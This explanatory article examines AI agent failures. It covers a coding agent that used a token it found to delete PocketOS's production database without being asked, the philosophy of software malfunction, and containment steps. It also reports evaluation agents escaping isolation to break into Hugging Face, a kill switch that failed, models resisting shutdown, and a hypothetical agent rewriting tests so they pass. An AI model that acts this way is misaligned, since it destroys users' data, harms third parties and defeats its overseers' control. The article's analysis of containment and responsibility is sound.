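# When an AI agent malfunctions and causes harm: responsibility, diagnosis, containment and autonomy

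## What an AI agent is and what can go wrong when it acts

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, or sending requests to other companies' servers. A chatbot produces text and leaves any action to a person. Agents now write software, carry out research and shop online for their users. Because an agent acts directly, its mistakes can take effect before anyone has read what it was doing.

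Some of the most widely reported failures come from programming. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website and years of course data to Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which gave the automation wrong information about what was real and what was safe to delete. Amazon's cloud support staff helped him recover the data. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that another Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just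 over 100 seconds.

Lemkin had a prohibition in force when the deletion happened, whereas Grigorev's own configuration pointed the agent at the wrong system. So although the accidents look the same from the outside, the two men would have different complaints to make, to different people. Explaining the difference requires some terms.

### The parts of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains at least one AI model and acts within some environment. This builds on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, under which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. The word "compound" is useful because when people say that "the AI" deleted something, they are talking about at least five things working together.

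- The **model** is the trained network. It takes in text (and sometimes images) and generates the next step, including the wording of any command. Many agents can run on one model at the same time.
- The **instructions** reach the model as text. They include standing rules from the company that built the agent, usually in a "system prompt", any rules that the customer adds for a project, and the request itself.
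- The **surrounding software** passes material to the model, executes the commands that come out, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the task ends. A developer who wants a person to approve certain actions can build the pause in here.
- The **tools** are the programs through which the agent reads and changes things, such as a web browser, a terminal or another company's API (an interface through which programs send each other commands).
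- The **credentials** are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems check before they carry out a command.

A rule in an agent's prompt makes some outputs less likely but does not prevent any of them, while a missing credential prevents the agent from taking actions that require it.

### The people around it

The *developer* builds the model or the agent, and different firms often build the two. The *deployer* puts the agent to work. The *user* gives it the task and need not be human. Feng and colleagues define a user as any entity, "human or AI", that issues the initial request. In their example, a chatbot receives a medical question and passes it to a specialised medical agent, so the chatbot has a user and is also the medical agent's user. In such a chain, there can be several requests between a person's last input and the action that caused the harm.

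Their framework concerns the user and the agent, so it leaves out two parties who matter after a failure. The *tool provider* runs the service the agent acts on. The *injured third party* suffers the harm, often without knowing that an agent was involved.

All of these parties appear in the case of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's database. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was Cursor, which comes from a different company, Anysphere, as ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* explains. The tool provider was Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, and the third parties were the rental businesses and the people who had booked cars with them. One party can hold more than one role. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists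 both PocketOS and its founder, Jer Crane, as deployers, and PocketOS was clearly harmed too.

### Autonomy, capability and permission

Three properties of an agent are easy to confuse. *Capability* is how well it can perform tasks. *Permission* is what its credentials and tools technically allow it to do. *Autonomy*, as Feng and colleagues define it, is the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement".

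They argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy does not simply rise with capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on simple, well-defined work. They also separate autonomy from "agency", the capacity to act intentionally, which covers access to tools and is close to permission as defined here. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has very little agency, yet it may run calculations in the background all day with nobody watching. Another agent may have many tools and stop regularly to ask for feedback. The distinction is useful because a person can change one property and leave the others alone. Withdrawing a token reduces permission and adding an approval step reduces autonomy, but neither change makes the model less capable.

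Feng and colleagues grade autonomy in five levels, named after the role that remains for the user. They use the same setup and request at every level to show that only this role needs to change. The agent is a model that can operate graphical interfaces, with tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and it shares an ordinary computer with the user. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

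| Level | The user is | What happens to the request | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on demand and offers code completions. | Direct the whole workflow; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data. | Edit the agent's work and take over any part of it at any time. |
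| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, asking the user which literature to explore further and whether the references are reliable. | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but not take control directly. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks datasets and a report format by itself. It stops when it needs a login or an API key, and for a yes or no on the format. | Approve, refuse, supply credentials, and list beforehand the actions that need approval. |
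| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the full report, with code and figures, and works around obstacles alone. | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is smaller than it looks in the table, but probably more important. At level 3 the agent asks what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it makes that choice itself and asks the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a disengaged user may approve level 4 requests without reading them, and that an agent that must seek approval for consequential actions first has to recognise which actions are consequential. They are openly doubtful about level 5, because small errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes, and they accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where the agent's actions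 cannot affect the outside world, and for tasks where human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse.

The scale is limited as a guide to failures because it grades an agent's design, meaning the role the developer intended the user to have. An agent that should stop for approval before a risky action may act without stopping, and an investigator can then learn from its official level only what should have happened. The level also depends on the setting, so the same model can be at level 1 in one product and level 4 in another.

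### The deletion of the PocketOS database

There are two first-hand accounts of the case. Crane posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X on Saturday 25 April 2026, about thirty hours after the event and before he knew whether the data would be recovered. The next week, Railway's engineer Abdelwahab gave the provider's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

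On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent was working on what Crane calls a routine task in the company's staging environment, the copy of a system that programmers use for testing. (The live system, which customers depend on, is called "production".) The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but by Crane's account it set out on its own initiative to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of permanent storage.

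The agent needed a token to do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to do anything else in the company's Railway account, including delete volumes. Crane writes that he did not know this.

The agent then sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The API did not require confirmation. Abdelwahab explains that it handled the request like one from a customer's deployment script and ran the command because the token was valid.

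Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems by hand, would have delayed the same deletion for 48 hours and allowed it to be undone. The API had no such delay at the time, though Railway has since added one. This difference had already caused trouble for another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

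The backups appeared to be gone too. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and according to the documentation Crane quotes, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy he could find was three months old. He alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, and restored the old copy while he waited for an answer. When people came to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newer customers had no account in the restored database, but the billing system kept charging them.

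Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In a reply he calls a confession, the agent said it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It cited a standing rule against destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user explicitly requests them. The rule as quoted does not mention storage volumes, but the agent extended it to them, calling the deletion of a volume far worse than the rule's examples.

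Railway recovered the data that weekend. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's post announcing the recovery, dated 27 April; Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, places the announcement on Sunday the 26th. Crane and Cooper both say the restoration took 30 minutes, counting from when they were in touch with each other, not from the deletion on Friday. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site regardless of the customer's setup, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. He does not specify which copy the PocketOS data came from.

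### What remains in dispute

Press reports differ on the agent's task. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent was performing "infrastructure optimisation" and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. Neither version matches Crane's post, and Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that nobody told the agent to delete a database. The first-hand accounts deserve more weight here, although neither man says what the staging task was.

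The size of the loss is easier to settle, as PocketOS apparently recovered all its data. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, and Techzine reported that the data of recent months could not be fully recovered. Both fit the situation on Saturday, when Crane wrote his post, but thirty hours was the time since the deletion, and he described his customers as operational, with large gaps in their data. After the recovery, Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS was back "with all their data", and Crane's follow-up mentions nothing missing. Neither describes a check of the records, so Tom's Hardware's wording, "apparently in full", seems about right. Even if nothing is missing, the deletion disrupted Saturday and led to hours of manual work.

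The two sides conflict mainly over the token. Crane says customers cannot limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that customers could create narrower tokens, for a single workspace or a single project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He concedes that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. But he distinguishes the tokens only by where they apply, and his answer leaves open whether PocketOS could have made one that could only change domains. There is also a smaller disagreement about how the agent got the token. Leib reports that Cooper told ABC News the customer's AI had been "granted" it, while Crane and Cooper's own colleague Abdelwahab both write that the agent found it.

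ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company in the days after the recovery. The available account therefore comes from the customer and the cloud provider, and each had some interest in who was blamed.

People dealing with a failure like this one first judge whether the agent malfunctioned, though they may need to stop it and start undoing the damage before they are sure. They preserve the evidence and report the failure, then look for the cause. Once they know the cause, they can consider who is morally responsible, who is legally liable, and how much each party should pay. They must then decide whether to reduce the agent's autonomy, what to restrict, and under what conditions to lift the restriction.

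## Judging whether the agent malfunctioned

Saying that the PocketOS agent malfunctioned means that it was supposed to do something else. The damage alone does not show this, because a program for erasing disks also destroys data when it works correctly. The judgement requires a standard that the agent failed to meet. If the agent fell short of that standard, somebody has to change the agent. If it met the standard, the fault lies in the orders, the permissions or the standard itself, and a better agent might have done the same damage.

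### What a thing is supposed to do

*Functions From Regulation* (2004) begins with a stapler. A loaded stapler that doesn't join sheets of paper is malfunctioning, and it can malfunction because somebody designed it to staple. The heart is harder to explain because nobody designed it, yet doctors say that a diseased heart functions badly. Much of the philosophical work on function is an attempt to explain why they are justified in saying this.

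*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines a thing's function by its history. Roughly, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, and if it exists partly because they did. A heart's function is to pump blood because ancestral hearts pumped blood and so helped to spread the genes that build hearts. A thing can also acquire a function from whatever produced it, as a new tool does from its maker's purpose. It need not be able to perform that function now. Millikan's example is a can opener that will not open a can however hard anyone forces it. It counts as defective because opening cans is still its function. The philosopher Karen Neander also holds that a body part malfunctions when it cannot do what natural selection favoured it for doing. In *Functional analysis and the species design* (2017), she argues that a notion of normal function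 has a place in explanations of how bodies and brains operate.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, uses the word "function" differently. He argues that pumping explains how blood circulates in the system containing the heart, but not why vertebrates have hearts. On this account, a part's function is its contribution to the workings of a larger system, whether or not anyone wanted that contribution. But a part has a function only if it can perform it, so a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping and cannot fail at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives this as the main criticism of applying such theories to artefacts, because if the function is whatever the device actually does, there is no independent measure of correctness. An investigator can use Cummins's notion to work out what each part contributed to a failure,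 but not to decide whether there was a failure.

Cummins himself makes an exception for artefacts. The function of a sundial's pointer does explain why it is there, because it is the reason somebody put it there. In *Technical Functions* (2010), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas develop this appeal to intention through the idea of a use plan, a series of actions by which a user can reach a goal with the artefact's help. Designers work out the plan and communicate it to users, and the artefact's function is what it has to do for the plan to succeed. Judging a malfunction therefore also involves considering what the user did. If the plan for a coding agent requires users to keep live credentials out of its reach, and a user leaves one in a nearby file, the user has departed from the plan too. In a 2026 article listed on his PhilPeople page, Jeroen de Haas defends a related view of software, that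 a program's function reflects the effect its designer intended it to have on its environment.

In computing, the intention usually takes the form of a specification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a definition becomes a specification when somebody gives it authority over a device, so that it provides the criteria of "correctness and malfunction". A client may change her mind and revise the specification, but without one there is no way to judge whether the device works.

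### Whether software can malfunction at all

Software does not wear out. *When Good Software Goes Bad* (2014) describes the view that, in theory, a working program will therefore keep working as long as its hardware does, so a bug that surfaces after years of use must have been a flaw in the original design or implementation. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) develop this view into an argument in *On malfunctioning software*.

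They distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An item *dysfunctions* if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of items of its type. For example, a starter motor with missing teeth sometimes fails to start the car, and a cracked windscreen wiper leaves streaks. An item *misfunctions* if it can do its job but has a side effect that normal items of its type don't have and that gives people a reason not to use it. Their example is a film camera that took good pictures but could overheat and burn the photographer.

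Floridi and colleagues treat not burning anyone as a constraint on how a camera performs its function of taking pictures. Including that constraint in the function itself would turn every misfunction into a dysfunction. They reject this because the list of harms a camera should not cause has no end, so nobody could finish stating its function. For a side effect to count as a misfunction, they also require it to be avoidable. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions because other ovens cook without doing so. Petrol cars pollute without misfunctioning, as long as drivers have no comparable alternative available without extraordinary effort.

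Next they ask where a fault can enter as people make a program. Their example is *factorial*, a small program that multiplies a whole number by every smaller whole number down to 1, so the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.

| Level | What *factorial* needs | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | To obtain the factorial of an integer | The goal is ill-defined and nothing could meet it |
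| Function definition | Integers go in and integers come out | The definition covers all real numbers |
| Algorithm design | Return 1 for 0; otherwise multiply *n* by the factorial of *n* − 1 | The algorithm adds instead of multiplying |
| Programming | Commands in the language C that express the algorithm | The code does not express it correctly |
| Physical implementation | A machine with enough memory | A cooling fan stops and the processor overheats |

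Suppose the algorithm adds where it should multiply. For the number 4, it returns 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 11, and every copy does the same on every working computer. To dysfunction, a copy has to do worse than other copies of its type, but all copies contain the same instructions and so perform equally well on sound hardware. If one copy does worse because a chip has melted, the hardware is at fault. If the error arose when the program was translated into machine code, the fault lies with the compiler, the separate program that translates it. So, on this argument, a copy of a program cannot dysfunction.

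A single copy cannot misfunction either, because there are no normal copies to compare it with. In 2008, for example, a patch for the online game EVE Online used the file name boot.ini, which the operating system already used for its start-up instructions. Every copy of the patch had this fault, and several thousand computers would no longer start.

Floridi and colleagues do allow that a *type* of software can misfunction compared with another type. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, while OpenOffice Writer does not. If Word were the only word processor, they would compare it with a possible program that met the same general requirements without restarting. They still attribute the restarting to an error of design or specification, for which they hold only the designer responsible.

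The weak point in Floridi and colleagues' account seems to be the standard they apply to the faulty copy. In another of their examples, a programmer who meant to multiply *x* by *y* writes a program that adds them. They judge each copy of the program against addition and conclude that it works. This comes close to the difficulty with Cummins's account, because the standard for each copy is then whatever the copy does. They can still say that the *design* is wrong, since they judge it against the specification. But someone who asked for 3 × 4 and received 7 may reasonably think that her copy did not do what it was supposed to.

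De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply by rejecting two assumptions behind the argument. The first is *complete control*, the assumption that engineers determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. De Haas and Houkes reject this because software has become too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably. The second is *self-containedness*, the assumption that the software is a single unit that determines the machine's behaviour on its own. They reject this because many people's activities now shape how software is made and how it runs. A program's performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error.

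If every fault that is not a hardware failure is a design error, software engineers are responsible for more than the makers of other things, who can sometimes blame wear and tear. De Haas and Houkes do not accept this. Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025) summarises their paper as saying that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who, if anyone, could have anticipated it. On this view, engineers can still be responsible, but proving it requires showing what they could have foreseen, not just that harm occurred.

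### Agents whose behaviour nobody wrote

In Floridi and colleagues' examples, people write the programs line by line, but the model inside an agent is trained on data. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* describes a learned system as a mathematical function that an optimisation procedure fits to a set of data. The procedure is typically stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in the model in many small steps. People write the training procedure, but it contains no instruction to delete a storage volume when an agent's login details do not match.

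Part of the argument still holds after this change. All copies of a model contain the same numbers, so none is worse than the others. Two runs may still differ because the software usually chooses each piece of output partly at random. One run may delete a database where another asks for help. Floridi and colleagues give the similar example of a cheap dart gun that often misses but does not dysfunction as long as it hits as often as other guns of its type. Likewise, one disastrous run does not show that the copy of the model behind it is defective, and replacing that copy with a fresh one does not change the chance of another disaster.

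"Design error" is harder to apply to a trained model. An investigator of *factorial* can point to the plus sign and say what should have been there, but she may find no such place in a trained model. In a sense, everything the model does results from its design, because a developer chooses the data and the training objective. So if she can't point to a specific mistake, calling the behaviour a design error adds little to calling it unwanted.

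Agents also depend on things outside themselves. The PocketOS agent ran on a model that many other agents used, and it differed from them partly in having access to a file that contained a powerful token. Floridi and colleagues could answer that access to such a file makes it a different type of agent. But that type would then include things that neither Anthropic nor Anysphere had designed, which undermines the claim that only the designer is responsible. De Haas and Houkes have the better case here.

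Learned systems also pose a problem for the historical account of function. Training resembles the selection Millikan describes because it strengthens whatever scored well before. If a developer rewarded a coding agent for passing tests, and the agent sometimes passed them by tampering with them, then tampering has the kind of history that could make it a function of the agent. But the developer wanted working code, and the agent can also derive a function from that purpose. Whoever decides whether the agent malfunctioned should probably judge it by the developer's purpose and use the training history to explain its behavior.

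Even knowing the agent's purpose may not help much in judging a particular action. The specification of *factorial* determines the right answer for every integer within its range, but an instruction like "Fix the staging environment" leaves open thousands of possible commands, and nobody could list all the harmful ones in advance. Floridi and colleagues kept the same endless list out of the camera's function. Disputes about agents therefore often concern unwritten constraints, and misfunction is often a more useful idea than dysfunction.

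An investigator can test for a malfunction by putting comparable agents in a copy of the same situation and seeing whether they finish the task without the damage. The situation has to be specific. Floridi and colleagues require that a type of software "typically" produce the side effect, but their hypothetical version of Microsoft Word restarts only after a particular series of actions. Similarly, an agent that deletes a database once in ten thousand tasks might do it almost every time a login fails and a powerful access token is available.

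### Four possible standards

Written instructions are the easiest standard to check an agent's actions against. They existed before the failure, so nobody can adapt them afterwards to suit the result. But they can leave gaps. The git rule that the PocketOS agent quoted, read literally, did not forbid it to delete a volume.

The user's intention fills many of the gaps. Crane, for example, plainly did not want to lose his database. But people rarely have a view in advance about every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Saul Kripke's argument that everything in a person's mental history is compatible with her having meant either addition or a different operation, "quus". Before a task, a user's thoughts about volume identifiers she has never seen are at least as indefinite. After a failure, she may also benefit from remembering those thoughts a particular way. It helps to ask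 what she would have answered if the agent had consulted her first. If the user is another agent, the investigator has to trace the orders back to the last person who gave one.

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These rules apply regardless of who the user is, so an agent can break them by doing what its user asks. But developers write the rules themselves, so if breaking them is what counts as a malfunction, a developer could reduce its agents' malfunctions by requiring less of them. When one company builds the model and another builds the agent, the investigator also has to establish whose rules covered the action.

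Finally, an agent can be judged by what a reasonable person would accept, knowing what it was for and how well such agents generally work. This resembles the "justified expectation" in Floridi and colleagues' account, though courts have their own tests for defective products. The standard takes account of people who never wrote an instruction or chose a developer, such as the customers who arrived to collect a rental car. But it is vague, and hindsight makes it harder to apply, because a risk seems obvious once the database is gone. It also changes over time. Floridi and colleagues expected that people might come to regard car pollution as a misfunction once clean cars were widely available, and the same could happen with mistakes that users of agents now tolerate.

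These standards can give opposite answers. Suppose a user tells an agent to switch off a virus scanner to speed up a job, and the agent refuses because its developer's rules forbid it. The agent failed by the written instructions and the user's intention, but did well by the developer's rules. A reasonable person's judgment might depend on whose computer it was.

The instructions are the best evidence, so it makes sense to begin with them and use the user's intention to fill gaps and correct over-literal readings. Together, the instructions and the user's intention mostly establish what the agent's job was. The developer's rules and reasonable expectations mostly limit how the agent may do that job, and a user cannot always waive those limits because some of them protect other people. If these standards conflict, anyone who concludes that the agent malfunctioned should state which standard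 the conclusion rests on, because the user, the developer and the injured party might each choose a different one.

### Misuse, attack, misalignment and bad luck

Floridi and colleagues exclude improvised uses from malfunction, so a telephone used as a doorstop does not malfunction when it fails to hold the door open. This exclusion works less well for misuse of an agent, where the agent causes harm because a person directed it to. Unlike a telephone, an agent can refuse, and its developer may intend it to refuse certain orders. If it obeys one of those orders, the agent has malfunctioned and the user has also misused it.

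An attacker might hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page might follow them. If people could justifiably expect the agent to ignore such instructions, it malfunctioned by following them. If no comparable agent would have resisted, this one performed as well as others of its type, and the person who let it read hostile pages has more to justify.

An agent may malfunction because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. Showing this requires evidence beyond the harmful command itself, because an agent with a mistaken belief can issue the same command as one with a wrong aim. The PocketOS agent may have been trying to do what its user wanted but guessed wrongly about how the storage worked. Conversely, a misaligned agent may do no harm for a long time.

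An agent can also cause harm through bad luck, without malfunctioning. Floridi and colleagues judge an artefact by what it is able to do rather than by the result of a single use, because an anti-aircraft missile in perfect order can still miss its target. Suppose an agent checks that no live system uses a volume and obtains permission to delete it, but a colleague connects a live database a second before the command arrives. The database is lost, but the agent did what it should. Good luck does not excuse a malfunction either, so the recovery of PocketOS's data has no bearing on whether the agent should have deleted it.

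Official usage is broader. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an expert assessment chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts ordinary unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions, so harm from a misaligned agent also falls into that category. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Because this includes harm from use, people can report an incident before settling whether anything malfunctioned.

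### Reaching a verdict

An investigator can work through the question in five steps.

1. Decide what the verdict is about: the model, the agent as its deployer configured it, or a tool that the agent used.
2. Write down what that thing was supposed to do in the situation, and which standard says so. Do this before studying the damage, if possible.
3. Compare the standard with what the agent did, not with how things turned out. Failing to do the job is a dysfunction, and doing unintended harm along the way is a misfunction.
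4. Ask whether a comparable agent could have done the job without the harm and without extraordinary effort.
5. Record separately whether a person ordered the harm or an outsider induced it.

At PocketOS, the obvious thing to judge is the Cursor agent as the company had set it up. Its written rules did not settle the matter, but nobody had asked for a deletion, and few people would accept one as a remedy for a failed login. The deletion was also avoidable. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reprints the agent's reply to Crane, in which it said it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. The reply is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, but those options clearly existed. So the agent misfunctioned. It may also have dysfunctioned if it never finished the staging task, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions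 whether it did.

Whether Railway's API malfunctioned is a separate question. According to Financial Express, Cooper's first answer to Crane was that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab's account suggests that the API worked as designed, which rules out a dysfunction. But Railway's dashboard already had safeguards against the same deletion, so the API could have had them too. Their absence comes close to what Floridi and colleagues call the misfunction of a type.

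In one hypothetical case, an office manager orders an agent to erase records that an auditor has asked to see, and the agent erases them and touches nothing else. It followed both her instructions and her intention, so it did not dysfunction, and the harm is misuse. The agent also malfunctioned if it had enough information to recognise the situation and either its developer's rules required a refusal or a reasonable person would have expected one. An auditor's letter in the same folder would probably have given it enough information. If the manager asked only for the removal of "old files" and nothing suggested otherwise, the harm is misuse alone.

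An agent that cheats can satisfy its instructions and still fail. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program until all its tests pass, and the agent rewrites the tests so that they pass whatever the program does. The user cared about the tests only as evidence that the program worked. The program still does not work, so the agent dysfunctioned even if it damaged nothing else. It may also have been misaligned, but the altered tests do not show whether it was pursuing a passing result for its own sake. The developer cannot reasonably blame the user for setting a poor target if comparable agents given the same request repair the program or report that they cannot.

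## Stopping the agent and undoing the damage

A person who sees an agent deleting files can stop it before deciding whether it has malfunctioned. Stopping it requires less evidence than concluding that it malfunctioned, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm. Stopping an agent that was doing its job loses its user a few minutes, whereas failing to stop one that is destroying a live database may lose the data permanently. The cause makes no difference at this stage, since an agent that misunderstood its task deletes files just as fast as one following an attacker's instructions.

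Stopping the agent is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the agent is doing harm, *L* is the further loss that a stop would then prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping. Suppose an interruption costs $200 and the loss could reach $50,000. Even a 1% chance that the agent is doing harm justifies a stop, because 1% of $50,000 is $500. Sometimes *C* is much larger, and the same chance of harm may not justify a stop.

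### The steps in order

Someone working alone should probably take these steps in order, because the early ones prevent further damage and the later ones repair the damage already done. A team can do several at once.

1. Detect the failure. The alarm may come from monitoring software, a user, a tool provider or an injured third party. Whoever receives it has to choose how sure to be before acting, and weak evidence is enough when a stop is cheap.
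2. Pause or kill the agent. A pause keeps the agent's working state, so it can resume later and investigators have more to examine. Killing the process may destroy anything it had not saved. A pause is better if something outside the agent enforces it, but if nobody is sure that the pause works, it is safer to kill the process.
3. Revoke credentials. The choice is between the credentials that somebody gave the agent and all those it could have read. The wider choice is safer. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to the task, so a list of credentials issued for the task would have missed it.
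4. Isolate connected systems. A deployer can disconnect either the agent's machine or the system that is suffering the damage. Disconnecting the agent's machine disturbs fewer people, but doesn't help if harmful commands are also arriving from elsewhere. Making a database read-only is a compromise, since customers can still look things up in it.
5. Find other copies with the same fault. The fault may lie in the model, the instructions, the tools or the credentials, and until somebody knows which, the cautious choice is to pause every agent that could do similar damage. A deployer can do this only for its own agents. As the commentator Alex Goryachev points out, a company that runs agents on another firm's model can shut down only its own integration, so it has to alert the developer about the rest.
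6. Reverse what can be reversed. Often the choice is between restoring an old copy now, as Crane did, and waiting for a better one. Anyone who restores an old copy may later have to merge the new entries in it with the recovered data. The agent must lose its access first, or it may damage the restored copy too.
7. Warn those affected. An early warning will have gaps in it, while a late one may be useless. The car-rental businesses needed to know on Friday evening that their bookings were missing, because customers were coming on Saturday morning. Warning people comes last here only because it doesn't stop the agent. It should begin as soon as somebody is free to do it.

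### What outlasts the agent's process

Killing the process prevents the agent from issuing new commands, but whatever it has already set up elsewhere stays in place. Closing Cursor would not have stopped Railway's servers from accepting the PocketOS token, so another copy of the agent, or anyone else who found the file containing it, could still have used it. Even revoking a credential may not end all access, because some systems check it only when a connection starts and let open connections continue.

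Scheduled actions can also take effect after the agent is stopped. The agent may have told a server to run a script every night, or sent another company a request that is still in a queue. Abdelwahab explains that when a customer applies certain changes on Railway, the system triggers a separate workflow that deletes a volume after a delay. Railway runs that workflow, so stopping the agent that requested the deletion would not cancel it. Somebody has to go through the agent's recent commands, find those that have not taken effect yet, and cancel each one in the system where it is waiting.

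An agent that is still running when its credentials are revoked may try to work around the resulting error. At PocketOS, revoking the token would have given the agent one more credential error to work around. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, sometimes making things worse as it tries to fix the first error. Operators should therefore stop the agent before revoking its credentials, unless nobody can reach it.

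The stop mechanism should also work without the agent's cooperation. Some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, as Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* (2025) reported. Typing "stop" into the conversation is therefore less reliable than ending the process from outside.

### When an abrupt stop does harm

Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one company's system to another's, and removes each batch from the old system before adding it to the new one. Stopping the agent between those two steps leaves some customers in neither system. Within a single database, programmers can prevent this with a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. They often can't use one when the work spans two companies.

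A month after the PocketOS deletion, Railway itself was abruptly cut off. No agent was involved, but the case shows how far the effects of an abrupt stop can spread. On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud, which hosted part of Railway's infrastructure, wrongly suspended Railway's account. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes a platform-wide outage that lasted about eight hours. At first the suspension took down only what Railway ran on Google's machines. But Railway's network relied on those machines for routes to everything else, and once the stored routes expired, customers' systems on other machines became unreachable too. According to the summary by daily.dev (2026), disks, computing and networking each had to be restored separately after Google lifted the suspension.

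An agent that other systems depend on therefore needs a planned way to stop. It might finish the current batch and then pause, or hand control to a simpler program. If only one kind of action is dangerous, the deployer may be able to block it and let the other work continue. These measures would have mattered little at PocketOS, where the agent was doing a routine task in staging and killing it immediately would have disrupted very little.

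### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An agent is much harder to stop when its operator does not know it is causing harm. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which it does not name.

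OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, and Fortune's coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and, on 16 July, disclosed it. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

Each company could do only part of the containment. Hugging Face could close its systems to the intruders and revoke its own credentials, but it could not stop agents running on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could stop them but had not yet connected them with the attack. A victim's public disclosure can therefore also alert the operator, if someone there compares it with what the company's agents were doing at the time.

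According to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*, nearly 700 agents were involved, so stopping one would have achieved little. OpenAI responded across its research clusters. It writes that immediately after the incident it paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code.

By September, another OpenAI agent had got past network restrictions during training. According to Clubic, an alert reached OpenAI's staff within fifteen minutes, but they took two and a half hours to cut off the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. Part of any such delay may be deliberate. OpenAI told members of Congress in a letter on 2 September, described by Alex Goryachev, that its staff had 30 minutes to verify that an alert was real, after which a person decided what to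 do.

### OpenAI's Control Room

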